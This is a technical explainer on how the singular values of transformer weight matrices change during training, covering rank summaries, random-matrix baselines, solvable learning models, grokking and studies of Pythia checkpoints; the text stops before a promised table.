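# Singular values of transformer weight matrices over training as a sign of emerging structure

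## Singular values and the numbers that summarise them

The singular values of a matrix are non-negative numbers that measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, stores nearly everything it learns in matrices of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers who study how such networks learn compute the singular values of each weight matrix at intervals during training and plot them against time. Some of the curves stay flat for thousands of steps and then bend sharply. A bend may mark the moment when the network acquired some new structure, such as a general rule in place of a memorised list of answers, but the bend alone does not prove it.

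Tracking singular values is attractive because it requires only the weights and no prior idea of what the network has learned. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) recommend it for roughly these reasons in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*. They note that other researchers have fully worked out the algorithm a network learns for a toy task such as addition, but that nobody should expect such a precise account of a large model. Singular values can still be used when one does not know what to look for. Whether a bend in the curve should be read as a sign of emerging structure depends on which number was measured, and the literature uses overlapping names for several different numbers.

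### Weight matrices and checkpoints

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of two-part blocks then updates these vectors. In the attention part of a block, the query and key matrices convert each token's vector into two shorter ones, and the product of one token's query vector with another token's key vector sets how much information passes between the two tokens. The value matrix determines what passes, and the attention output matrix writes the result back into the main vector. Most transformers run several of these operations in parallel, each known as an attention head. The other part of the block is a small conventional network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Its input matrix expands the vector into a wider layer, a nonlinear function acts on every entry,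 and its output matrix returns the vector to its original width. Some papers call the input and output matrices the up-projection and the down-projection, and some models add a third matrix, the gate. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Transformer weight matrices vary widely in size. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) uses a one-block transformer that adds numbers modulo 97. Its embedding is 97 by 128, its MLP input matrix is 128 by 512, and each of its four heads has query, key and value matrices of 128 by 32. A language model has the same kinds of matrices, but they are far larger, and each block has its own attention and MLP matrices.

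Training starts from random weights. At each step, an optimiser changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, the measure of the network's error. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, the decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step, so a weight changed only by decay keeps about 2 per cent of its size after 4,000 steps.

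A matrix's spectrum is the list of its singular values from largest to smallest. To record spectra over training, researchers compute this list for every matrix in each checkpoint, which is a saved copy of all the weights at one step. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), for example, follows the four attention matrices in all 12 layers of a language model over 30,000 steps. The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely changes can be timed. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) measures the training time of the language model Pythia in units of 1,000 updates, and at that scale two events 300 updates apart look simultaneous.

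### The singular value decomposition

The 2 by 2 matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) sends the input (1, 1), which has length 1.41, to (4, 0), which has length 4, so it stretches that input by a factor of 2.83. It sends (1, −1) to (0, −2), stretching it by a factor of 1.41. The two inputs are at right angles, and so are the two outputs. The matrix stretches inputs in every other direction by a factor between 1.41 and 2.83. These two factors are its singular values, which can't be read directly from its four entries.

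Every matrix admits such a description. The singular value decomposition writes an m by n matrix W as

W = U S Vᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the vᵢ are input directions of length one at right angles to each other, the uᵢ are output directions with the same property, and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values, at most min(m, n) of them above zero. The matrix turns vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ. Each pair of directions (uᵢ, vᵢ) makes up the singular vectors belonging to σᵢ. One can compute the σᵢ as the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and geometrically they are the half-axes of the ellipsoid into which W deforms a sphere of radius one.

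The sum on the right also explains why people care about the order. Cutting it off after k terms gives the closest approximation to W among all matrices of rank k. If a few singular values tower over the rest, a few pairs of directions reproduce most of what the matrix does to a typical input. (Whether they reproduce what the *network* does is another matter, since real inputs are far from typical.)

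### Effective rank and stable rank

A large matrix has hundreds or thousands of singular values, so most papers reduce the spectrum to a single number, called a spectral summary. The oldest is the exact rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. It is nearly useless for following training because a random matrix already has the highest rank its shape permits, and training almost never brings a singular value to exactly zero.

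In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a substitute that varies smoothly. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all,

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

so that the shares pᵢ add up to one, as probabilities do. Then take their entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

with natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 when a single share equals one, and log k when k shares are equal. The effective rank is exp(H). A matrix with k equal singular values and no others therefore has effective rank k, and any unevenness among them pulls the number below k. Roy and Vetterli prove that it always lies between 1 and the exact rank, and that multiplying the whole matrix by a constant leaves it unchanged.

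The stable rank is simpler:

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The stable rank also runs from 1 to the exact rank and ignores overall scale. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) recommends it for numerical work because, unlike the exact rank, it changes continuously with the matrix. However, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that, despite its name, the stable rank has none of the fundamental properties of rank. For instance, adding a rank-one matrix can raise the exact rank by at most one. But if that matrix cancels most of a dominant direction and changes the singular values from (10, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1, 1), the stable rank rises from 1.03 to 4.

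For a matrix with singular values (4, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7, the entropy is 1.154, and the effective rank is exp(1.154), about 3.17. The stable rank is 19/16, about 1.19.

| Singular values | Exact rank | Effective rank | Stable rank | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.17 | 1.19 | 19 |
| 8, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.42 | 1.05 | 67 |
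| 4, ½, ½, ½ | 4 | 2.42 | 1.05 | 16.75 |

Doubling the top value gives the same effective rank and stable rank as halving the other three, because the last two spectra differ only by a factor of two. A fall in either number during training is called compression, but it may mean either that weaker directions shrank or that a strong direction grew and nothing else changed. Mehendale and Chopra report one matrix whose effective rank fell late in training while its largest singular value doubled, and another whose effective rank fell early because weight decay erased the random starting weights. The last column distinguishes the two cases here. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared weights, so researchers can often tell growth from shrinkage by logging the size of the weights alongside the effective rank. Publishing the whole spectrum shows directly which values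 changed.

The two summaries also respond differently to the same spectrum. Effective rank is never below stable rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025), a paper on adapting vision models, points out. No share is larger than p₁, so the entropy is at least −log p₁ and the effective rank is at least 1/p₁, which equals (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)/σ₁. Stable rank is the sum of the squares of these ratios σᵢ/σ₁, and since no ratio exceeds one, squaring them cannot increase the sum. A matrix with one singular value of 40 and a thousand singular values of 1 has a stable rank of about 1.6 and an effective rank of about 900. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) prefers effective rank because stable rank can be near one while many directions remain active. That suits the paper's aim of making models compressible, but stable rank is more sensitive to the arrival of one dominant direction.

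Papers define "effective rank" differently. Yunis and colleagues use the term for the entropy H itself, and plot H divided by the exact rank of the matrix; *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) does the same. Mehendale and Chopra, like *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), report the exponential of H, as Roy and Vetterli did. For a single matrix whose exact rank stays fixed, these measures rise and fall together, but by different proportions. When the exponential halves from 100 to 50, the entropy drops by only 15 per cent. Values of H divided by rank are also not comparable between matrices of different widths, since a perfectly flat spectrum scores 0.038 at rank 128 and 0.007 at rank 1,024.

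*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* uses the same name for yet another quantity, the smallest number of singular values that together hold 99 per cent of the spectrum's energy. That count is 4 in every row of the table above. Averaging over many matrices also requires choosing how to weight them. *Spectral Weight Decay* weights each matrix by its smaller dimension and leaves out the embedding and the output layer, while *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* weights by the number of parameters. Neither average shows which matrix changed. Other researchers track the shares pᵢ directly instead of summarising them, as in *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026), which calls them the "singular distribution".

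### The spectrum of an untrained matrix

An uneven spectrum is no evidence of learning, because random matrices have uneven spectra as well. If the entries of a large m by n matrix (with m at least n) are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, then nearly all its singular values lie between

s(√m − √n) and s(√m + √n).

This is the range of the Marchenko-Pastur law, which also gives the distribution within it. If a and b are the two ends of the range, the density at σ is √((b² − σ²)(σ² − a²)) / (πns²σ). With m = 1024, n = 256 and s = 0.02, √m and √n are 32 and 16, and the range runs from 0.32 to 0.96. The largest singular value is therefore about three times the smallest before training begins. For a square matrix, the lower end is zero and the ratio has no upper bound.

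The same formula gives the starting values of the summaries. The squared entries add up to about mns², so the stable rank of an untrained matrix is close to mn/(√m + √n)². This is 114 out of a possible 256 in the example, so a stable rank far below the width of the matrix is normal before training. Effective rank starts much closer to its maximum. In a second network that Mehendale and Chopra studied, the first layer started as a 128 by 194 matrix of random numbers. Its effective rank was 114.6 out of 128, while the formula gives a stable rank of about 39.

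A singular value outside the Marchenko-Pastur range is an outlier. Staats and colleagues interpret outliers as the places where a matrix has learned features of its data, and matrices without them as still close to their random start. The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices, but the singular values of real-sized random matrices are unlikely to fall far outside the range. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) shows that, for entries drawn from a normal distribution, the chance that any singular value falls more than ts outside the range is at most 2exp(−t²/2). Setting t = 4 in the example widens the range to between 0.24 and 1.04, and the chance that a random matrix has any singular value outside it is less than one in a thousand.

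The choice of s is more troublesome. Weight decay shrinks matrices during training, so Staats and colleagues fit the law with each matrix's current standard deviation rather than its initial one. This is sensible, but it makes the range move during training. Suppose the bulk of the weights in the example shrinks to half its size while one singular value stays at 0.6. The range is now 0.16 to 0.48, so a value that started inside the range has become an outlier without growing.

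### The power-law exponent

Once training has pulled many singular values upward, the top of the spectrum often thins out gradually instead of stopping at a sharp edge. The power-law exponent, alpha, describes how gradually. Let x stand for a squared singular value. Above some cut-off x₀, one supposes that the density of such values falls off as x to the power −alpha, and then estimates alpha from the k values in that tail as

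alpha = 1 + k / (log(x₁/x₀) + … + log(xₖ/x₀)).

When x doubles, the number of values above x falls to a half if alpha is 2 and to an eighth if alpha is 4. A smaller alpha therefore means a heavier tail, with more very large singular values. The spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1) has too few values to fit a meaningful alpha.

Unlike the other summaries, alpha assumes a particular shape for the spectrum, and that assumption can be wrong. The estimate also depends on the choice of cut-off. A common check of the fit is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. *Diffract* (2026) applied it to the attention weights of language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The spectra initially followed the Marchenko-Pastur law and had developed a power-law tail after 20 billion tokens of training. As training continued, the models improved but the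 fit got worse. The paper concludes that a power-law tail is necessary for better performance but not sufficient. At the least, an alpha reported without its goodness of fit is hard to interpret in a model that has trained for a long time.

### Grokking and induction heads

The claim that a change in the spectrum marks the emergence of structure requires independent evidence that structure emerged. Two phenomena most often provide this evidence.

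Grokking is generalisation to unseen data that comes long after a network has memorised its training data. The usual setting is arithmetic on remainders. The network trains on a fraction of all possible sums modulo some prime number and soon answers those perfectly, but it fails on the rest for a long time before learning them fairly quickly. Researchers date this change by the grokking onset, the first step at which accuracy on the held-out sums passes a threshold such as 95 per cent. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers memorised their sums within 250 steps, but the onset came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The long gap makes it easier to tell whether a change in the spectrum accompanies memorisation or generalisation. In ordinary training, a network fits the training data and generalises at much the same time, so the change could belong to either process.

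An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" once and the word "Marie" comes up again, an induction head raises the score of "Curie". This usually takes two heads in successive layers. The first records which token came before each token, and the second matches the current token against those records. Induction heads tend to form within a short period early in a language model's training, and researchers can test for them directly by feeding the model repeated random sequences. Their formation is therefore an event that researchers can date in models trained on real text, which usually lack a transition as clean as grokking.

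### Testing a claimed link

A drop in a matrix's effective rank at about the step where a network begins to generalise is not enough to show that the two are linked. The rank could drop because the largest singular value grew or because the others shrank, in one matrix or in all of them, and a different summary might show no drop at all. The learning rate may also have changed on schedule at that time, or weight decay may have just finished removing the initial random weights. The timing would be little evidence of a link if the rank also dropped at the same step in a network that never generalised, or if another network generalised on time while its rank held steady. An experiment without such networks could not have disproved the link. Mehendale and Chopra found that effective rank also falls, though by much less, in networks that memorise and never grok, so they advise treating it as a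 signal of grokking only alongside negative controls of this kind.

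## Solvable models in which singular values rise one at a time

The habit of reading a rising singular value as a sign of learning comes from linear networks, which are simple enough to solve on paper. They multiply their input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear function in between. Under certain conditions, each singular value of the overall map corresponds to one pattern in the training data and rises from near zero to its final size as the network learns that pattern. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out when each singular value rises.

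### A linear network with two weight matrices

Their network multiplies an input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, so its output is BAx. The single matrix BA would compute the same function. However, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains in a review of this theory that adding the second matrix makes the learning problem non-convex and greatly changes the course of training.

If the components of the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, everything the model can learn from the training data is in the input-output correlation matrix, which is the sum of yxᵀ over all pairs of input x and target y. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength c. If the inputs are animals and the targets are their features, one mode might separate birds from fish, and c would measure how strongly the features reflect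 that distinction.

For a given mode, let a be the strength with which A carries the input direction into the hidden layer, and b the strength with which B carries it on to the output direction. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives

τ da/dt = b(c − ab),  τ db/dt = a(c − ab),

where the time constant τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each layer grows at a rate proportional to the strength of the other, so while both are tiny, neither moves much. If a and b start equal, the product z = ab, which is the network's current strength for the mode, obeys

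τ dz/dt = 2z(c − z).

The factor z keeps early growth slow, and the factor c − z stops it at the right value. Starting from z₀, the solution is

z(t) = c e^(2ct/τ) / (e^(2ct/τ) − 1 + c/z₀),

an S-shaped curve that reaches half of c at time (τ/2c) log(c/z₀ − 1). The learning time is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the mode.

In this example, two modes of strength 3 and 1 both start at 0.001. The table gives the times, in units of τ, at which each reaches a given share of its final strength.

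| Strength in the data | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

With a learning rate of 0.001, the strong mode reaches its halfway point near step 1,330 and the weak mode near step 3,450. When the strong mode is halfway up, the weak one is only at 0.014, and the strong mode is almost complete before the weak one has visibly started. In this model, the loss falls as each singular value rises. The squared error in the two modes, (3 − z)² for the strong one plus (1 − z)² for the weak one, drops from about 10 to about 1 with the first rise and from 1 to 0 with the second.

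A spectral summary of the same run would be more confusing. Although both singular values only rise, the effective rank of BA starts at 2, because the two values are initially equal, falls to 1.06 at time 1.70, and ends at 1.75.

The one-at-a-time order comes from multiplying weights together. For a chain of L matrices that start with equal strengths, Saxe and colleagues obtain

τ dz/dt = L z^(2 − 2/L) (c − z).

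With L = 1, the factor z disappears, so a mode that starts near zero reaches half strength at 0.69 time constants regardless of its c, and all the singular values rise together. With many layers, the exponent approaches 2, so growth from small values starts even more slowly and then speeds up more sharply.

### The conditions behind the solution

Besides linearity and uncorrelated inputs, the solution needs aligned layers. The output singular vectors of A must be the input singular vectors of B, so that each mode passes through the network without mixing with the others. Saxe and colleagues start the weights in this arrangement, which lasts throughout training. From other starting points, the modes compete for the hidden units, and the equations are hard to solve exactly. Researchers have mostly not found such alignment in practical networks.

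Another condition is balanced initialisation, meaning that a and b start equal. Small, unequal starting values nearly satisfy it, because a² − b² never changes during training. The two squares therefore stay nearly equal, and each layer ends near √c. The singular values of the separate matrices thus follow √z rather than z. For the mode of strength 3, each matrix ends with a singular value of 1.73 and reaches half of that at time 1.15, before the product reaches its halfway point at 1.33. Most measurements on transformers are of separate matrices, so their timing may not match that of the map the matrices compute together.

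The starting weights must also be small. Lowering z₀ from 0.001 to one millionth moves the halfway points to 2.49 and 6.91 but leaves the rises equally steep, so the plateaus lengthen and the steps stand out more. Raising z₀ to 0.5 removes the order, because the weak mode starts halfway up.

Saxe and colleagues tested how well the solution holds without these special starting weights by training networks on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 target features generated from a five-level binary tree. Items closer together in the tree share more features. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, as did networks with a tanh nonlinearity in the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. They expect related solutions to describe some nonlinear networks early in training,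 when small weights keep them approximately linear, and to become less accurate later.

Much of this theory's appeal comes from tree-structured data, where the strongest modes separate the broadest categories, so the network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of deep learning theory, notes that linear networks qualitatively capture how children's concepts differentiate, along with several other findings about conceptual development. A singular value that rises at a particular time could therefore correspond to a distinction we can name. Matching the two requires knowing the modes of the data, and nobody has a list of them for ordinary text.

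### Transformers with diagonal weights

Attention also multiplies trainable matrices together. A head's query and key matrices affect its output only through their product W_K W_Qᵀ, and its value and output matrices only through W_V W_Oᵀ. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin et al., 2023) proves that these products can gain rank in steps, even though attention is nonlinear.

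Their theorem concerns a transformer in which all four attention matrices of every head are diagonal and training changes only those matrices. The singular values of a diagonal matrix are the absolute values of its entries, and its rank is the number of entries that are not zero. Let a and b now be matching diagonal entries of the key and query matrices, or of the value and output matrices. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

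da/dt = b g,  db/dt = a g,

where g is the rate at which the loss would fall if the product ab increased. Apart from the time scale, these are Saxe and colleagues' equations with g in place of c − ab. The difference is that g can depend on every other weight in the network, so the entries no longer evolve independently.

Suppose all entries start at a tiny size ε. While they remain tiny, the network barely changes, so each g stays almost constant and each pair of entries grows exponentially at rate |g|. A pair reaches ordinary size after a time of about log(1/ε)/|g|, so the pair with the largest |g| gets there first. Until then, the loss stays on a plateau. The loss then drops in a time that is short compared with the plateau, and the weights settle near a new stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero. Each g takes a new value there, and the remaining entries resume growing from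 the sizes they have reached.

How clearly the stages separate depends heavily on ε. If the two fastest pairs have rates 0.5 and 0.4, then by the time the first reaches size 1, the second has grown to ε^0.2. For ε = 10⁻⁸ this is 0.025, still negligible. For ε = 0.01 it is 0.40, so the two rise almost together.

The theorem shows that as ε goes to zero, with time measured in units of log(1/ε), the weights at any moment within a stage converge to that stage's stationary point. Each new stage activates at most one more pair of entries, so at most one head in one layer gains rank, in only one of its two products and by no more than one.

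Boix-Adserà and colleagues had to assume that no two pairs reach ordinary size at the same moment, that each stationary point is a strict local minimum with respect to the entries already active, and that small disturbances do not change where a jump ends. They checked these assumptions on a single diagonal head that learned to imitate another from 1,000 random sequences of ten tokens. When they disturbed the active weights at five random times during training, the weights soon returned to their previous trajectory. Some stages were visible at a starting scale of 0.01, and they became sharper as the scale decreased to 10⁻³².

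The theorem requires smooth nonlinear functions, which rules out the common ReLU function (zero for negative inputs, unchanged for positive ones). It also excludes losses with exponential-like tails, such as cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. Under these losses, the weights may grow without settling. Practical training also uses finite steps and usually an optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's update separately. The proof therefore shows that rank can grow step by step in an attention mechanism, but not that it will in an ordinary language model.

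### Vision transformers and GPT-2

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then dropped the simplifying assumptions. They trained vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on the Wikipedia text collection Wikitext-103. They trained every layer, using full matrices, default starting weights and no weight decay. Most runs used Adam, and some repeated the CIFAR experiments with plain stochastic gradient descent.

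Random starting weights already have high rank, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues tracked the stable rank of the change in each product, W_K W_Qᵀ and W_V W_Oᵀ, since initialization. The stable rank rose gradually during training but stayed low. In GPT-2, the plotted values lie roughly between 1 and 6 in all 12 layers. The rise was smaller and less clear on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

In a further experiment, they multiplied the starting weights of a six-layer vision transformer by different factors. With smaller starting weights, the difference had lower rank and it was easier to see its main directions grow one after another, as one would expect from the theory. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the rising curves alone, because they directly varied the starting scale, which is a cause in the theory.

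On their own, the curves from Boix-Adserà and colleagues' experiments support gradual growth of rank in the learned change more than they support reading each increase as a separate piece of learning. Stable rank cannot fall below 1, so a value that starts close to 1 can hardly do anything but rise. The rise was also smooth, and several singular values may have grown at overlapping times, in which case the curves would not show one direction per stage. Boix-Adserà and colleagues did not match any increase to a particular ability, or compare these networks with one that memorised its training data without generalising.

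They also cite concurrent work by Zhao and colleagues, who observed a gradual rise of rank in the MLP layers of transformers.

### A difference that gains rank inside a matrix that loses it

The rank of the difference between the trained and initial matrices can rise while the effective rank of the full matrix falls. Suppose a 100 by 100 matrix starts as the identity, with all its singular values equal to 1, and training raises them to 10 one after another.

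| Directions raised | Rank of the difference | Effective rank of the full matrix | Stable rank of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 88.2 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 79.9 | 2.98 |
| 5 | 5 | 65.5 | 5.95 |

Each new direction adds one to the rank of the difference and makes the full spectrum less even, which lowers its effective rank. The stable rank of the full matrix falls sharply with the first direction and then rises. One paper reporting gradual rank increase and another reporting compression may therefore describe the same training run. Mehendale and Chopra measured falls in the effective rank of full matrices in grokking transformers, so their results do not contradict those of Boix-Adserà and colleagues.

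A low-rank difference between the trained and initial weights does not imply that the trained weights are low-rank, because the initial weights may already have high rank. Yu and Wu reported in 2023 that the weights of trained transformers are not low-rank, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues regard this as consistent with their own result for that reason. Comparing the two kinds of measurement requires a checkpoint from before the first training step.

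### When a learned direction becomes an outlier

Without the initial weights, researchers have to find the learned part of a matrix against a background of random numbers. Consider an m by n matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation s, and add to it a signal θuvᵀ, where u and v have length one. The signal alone has a single nonzero singular value, θ. For large matrices, the sum has an outlier only if

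θ > s(mn)^(1/4).

This sudden appearance is known as the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition, after the three mathematicians who described a transition of this kind in 2005. Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the upper end of the Marchenko-Pastur range, and its singular vectors have essentially no overlap with u and v. Above the threshold, the outlier lies at

√((θ² + s²m)(θ² + s²n)) / θ.

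For the 1,024 by 256 matrix with s = 0.02 from the previous section, the random range ends at 0.96 and the threshold is about 0.45. A signal of 0.40 therefore leaves no visible trace at the top of the spectrum, while a signal of 0.80 produces an outlier at about 1.10. The outlier is larger than the signal because noise adds to the stretching along the same direction. Its singular vectors also match the true directions only partly, with a squared cosine of about 0.77 on the side with 256 dimensions and 0.55 on the side with 1,024.

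A signal below the threshold can still have a large effect on the network. If the input is v, the matrix's output along u is 0.40 from the signal, plus or minus a random contribution of about 0.02. A later layer that reads the direction u would therefore receive a signal twenty times larger than the noise. The signal is invisible in the spectrum only because the largest singular value is a maximum over all input directions, and with so many directions the noise alone can scale some input by a factor of 0.96. Counting outlying singular values in a language model such as Pythia can therefore miss directions that the model has learned and uses.

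Weight decay lowers both the random range and the threshold, so it can reveal a direction that the network learned earlier. If the random entries halve and the signal stays at 0.40, the threshold falls to 0.23 and an outlier appears at about 0.55.

### Training as a spectral transition

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, built a theory of training around this threshold. In their solvable model, a single N by D matrix, the student, starts with random entries of variance σ²/D and learns to reproduce a teacher matrix uvᵀ of strength 1. The training data are unlimited random inputs with uncorrelated components. After t steps of size η, the student equals

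(1 − η)ᵗ × (its starting weights) + (1 − (1 − η)ᵗ) × (the teacher).

For step sizes below 1, every step shrinks the random part and strengthens the signal. An outlier appears once the signal exceeds the falling threshold, which happens at

t = −log(1 + r^(1/4) σ) / log(1 − η), with r = N/D.

With r = 0.5, σ = 1 and η = 0.01, this takes about 61 steps. By then the teacher's contribution to the student has reached 46 per cent of its final strength.

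The loss does not change abruptly when the outlier appears. The gap between student and teacher shrinks by the same factor, 1 − η, at every step, so the loss falls by about 2 per cent per step before and after the transition, and some 70 per cent of it has gone by then. In the linear network with two matrices, by contrast, the loss drops when a singular value rises. An abrupt change in the spectrum can therefore mark either a burst of learning or the point at which steady learning becomes visible, and one cannot tell which from a plot of outliers alone.

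Step size and starting variance determine whether the outlier appears. With r = 0.5 and σ = 1, any step size between 0.46 and 1 produces an outlier aligned with the teacher after a single update, a regime that Park and colleagues call ferromagnetic. With smaller steps, the signal stays within the noise for longer. With steps that are too large, an outlier may separate from the noise after the first update, but its alignment with the teacher fades as training continues. Even in this simple setting, then, an early outlier does not guarantee successful learning.

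Simulations with N = 100 matched the predicted position of the outlier and its alignment with the teacher. Park and colleagues extended the calculation to tanh and ReLU students, but only for the first update. In simulations, the boundaries they computed for that update still separated successful from unsuccessful training fairly well after 75 steps. Limited data narrow the range of step sizes that yield an outlier. With only one training example per input dimension, an outlier appears as the step size increases, then merges back into the random range after a small further increase.

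For a more realistic test, Park and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units to estimate age from about 20,000 photographs of faces. It reached a low test error only in a middle region of step sizes and starting variances. This task has no known teacher, so they compared the leading input singular vectors of the first weight matrix between runs with different random starting weights. In the successful region, several leading directions became similar across runs. When steps were too small for the starting variance, the directions stayed no more similar than random ones would be. When steps were somewhat too large, the runs shared mainly the top direction. The leading directions then largely matched the main directions of variation in the photographs, so the network had learned the statistics of its inputs but not much about age.

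This comparison needs only the weights of a few runs, and it can reveal shared structure that one list of singular values cannot. To tell whether that structure comes from the task or from the inputs, one still has to check the directions against the data, as Park and colleagues did. Their evidence on faces consists of final test errors and agreement between runs, so it does not show that an outlier detached when the network improved.

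A network with three hidden layers gave similar results, but the analysis covers only its first layer. In the inner layers, rotating or reordering the hidden units can change the singular vectors without changing what the network does, so two runs may have different singular vectors even when they have learned the same thing. Park and colleagues did not test transformers and left adaptive optimisers such as Adam to future work.

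## Pythia: weight spectra across a language model's checkpoints

Ordinary language models satisfy few of the assumptions of these solvable models, so finding out whether their spectra also change in steps requires measuring them. This requires copies of a model's weights from throughout training, which few developers had published before 2023. That year, the research group EleutherAI released them for Pythia, a family of language models built for studies of this kind.

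### The models and their checkpoints

For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. They kept the training text in the same order for every size. A full run takes 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in total. Every model has 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that.

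The eleven earliest checkpoints exist only in the second release (March 2023). In the first release, the series began at step 1,000, and models of three sizes (160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters) trained on batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million. Biderman and colleagues repeated their analyses on the new models and confirmed that the changes did not significantly affect the results. However, an early study of Pythia's spectra used the first release, so it could not cover training before step 1,000.

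### Spectra by type of matrix

*Basic facts about language models during training*, which the AI safety company Conjecture posted on a forum in 2023, follows five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, through 142 checkpoints. For each matrix, it plots the singular values against their position in the spectrum on log-log axes. If the k-th singular value is proportional to k^(−b), the points lie on a straight line of slope −b, and the power-law exponent alpha equals 1 + 1/(2b). A slope of −0.5 corresponds to an alpha of 2. Conjecture judged the shape of the spectra from these plots rather than from a fitted exponent, so "power law" here means a roughly straight line.

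The MLP matrices already had such a spectrum at the first checkpoint, and it changed little afterwards. The first block behaved differently from the others. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a block process the same input in parallel, so the first MLP receives the token embeddings before any attention has acted on them. Conjecture suggests that this MLP is in effect an extension of the embedding matrix.

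The attention output matrices looked close to random throughout training, apart from some fluctuation. Conjecture suggests that either these matrices did not train properly or a nearly random spectrum is best for their task, but does not choose between the two explanations.

Conjecture treated the query, key and value matrices as one "QKV" matrix. In some blocks, its spectrum developed outliers and a much heavier tail than in others, and these outliers kept developing late in training. The blocks that had them varied with model size. If the QKV matrix is the three matrices stacked on top of one another, an outlier could come from one of them or from several together, because the squares of their separate stretches add up. For example, a singular value of 5.2 could come from one matrix that stretches an input by 5.2, or from three that each stretch the same input by 3.

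The study also includes histograms of the individual weights. In the QKV matrices of all five models, the histogram changed fairly suddenly at around step 20,000, from the bell curve of the random start to a shape with a sharper peak and heavier tails. In the MLP matrices, this happened within the first few thousand steps. These results are distinct from the spectral ones because a histogram of weights does not determine a spectrum. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix would leave its histogram unchanged but would usually remove the outliers in its spectrum.

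### What the addendum revised

Conjecture published an addendum after readers asked what distribution the trained weights followed. It compares the singular values in a middle block of the 1-billion-parameter model with those of random matrices of the same shape, whose entries were drawn from a fitted normal or logistic distribution. The trained matrices had more singular values near zero than the normal comparison and a heavier tail than a logistic distribution or a power law would produce, so the power law in the original post is only a rough description. The attention output matrices, which the post had called nearly random, also had a small heavy tail.

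In the addendum, Conjecture also suggests that the architecture may determine the shape of the spectrum more than the text does. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, so a stack of layers computes a sum of many products of matrices. Conjecture simulated this with random 1,024 by 1,024 matrices and no training. After 10 to 20 layers, the singular values of the combined map resembled those of the trained weights. The model with 1 billion parameters falls within that range, with 16 layers. If the architecture does explain the shape, a heavy tail by step 1,000 would be poor evidence that the model has learned anything about language.

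The explanation is far from established. The simulated spectrum belongs to a stack of layers, and the simulation does not explain why a single weight matrix should come to resemble it. Conjecture also used the explanation to predict that matrices in later layers would look more random, because fewer layers follow them. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the MLP output and attention output matrices approximately fit this prediction. The matrices that read from the main vector did not, since their spectra stayed about the same with depth or became even heavier-tailed near the end of the network.

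### Outliers and the directions of the activations

Staats and colleagues analysed the query, key and value matrices separately in the 410-million-parameter model trained on text with near-duplicates removed. Besides the spectra, they measured how closely each matrix's input singular vectors aligned with the inputs it received. They ran text through the model, recorded the vectors that reached a given matrix, and computed the main directions in which these vectors varied. They then took the largest cosine between each input singular vector and any of those directions. Random directions in this model's 1,024 dimensions would give a value of about 0.1.

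The following table gives their results for block 10 of the model's 24 blocks.

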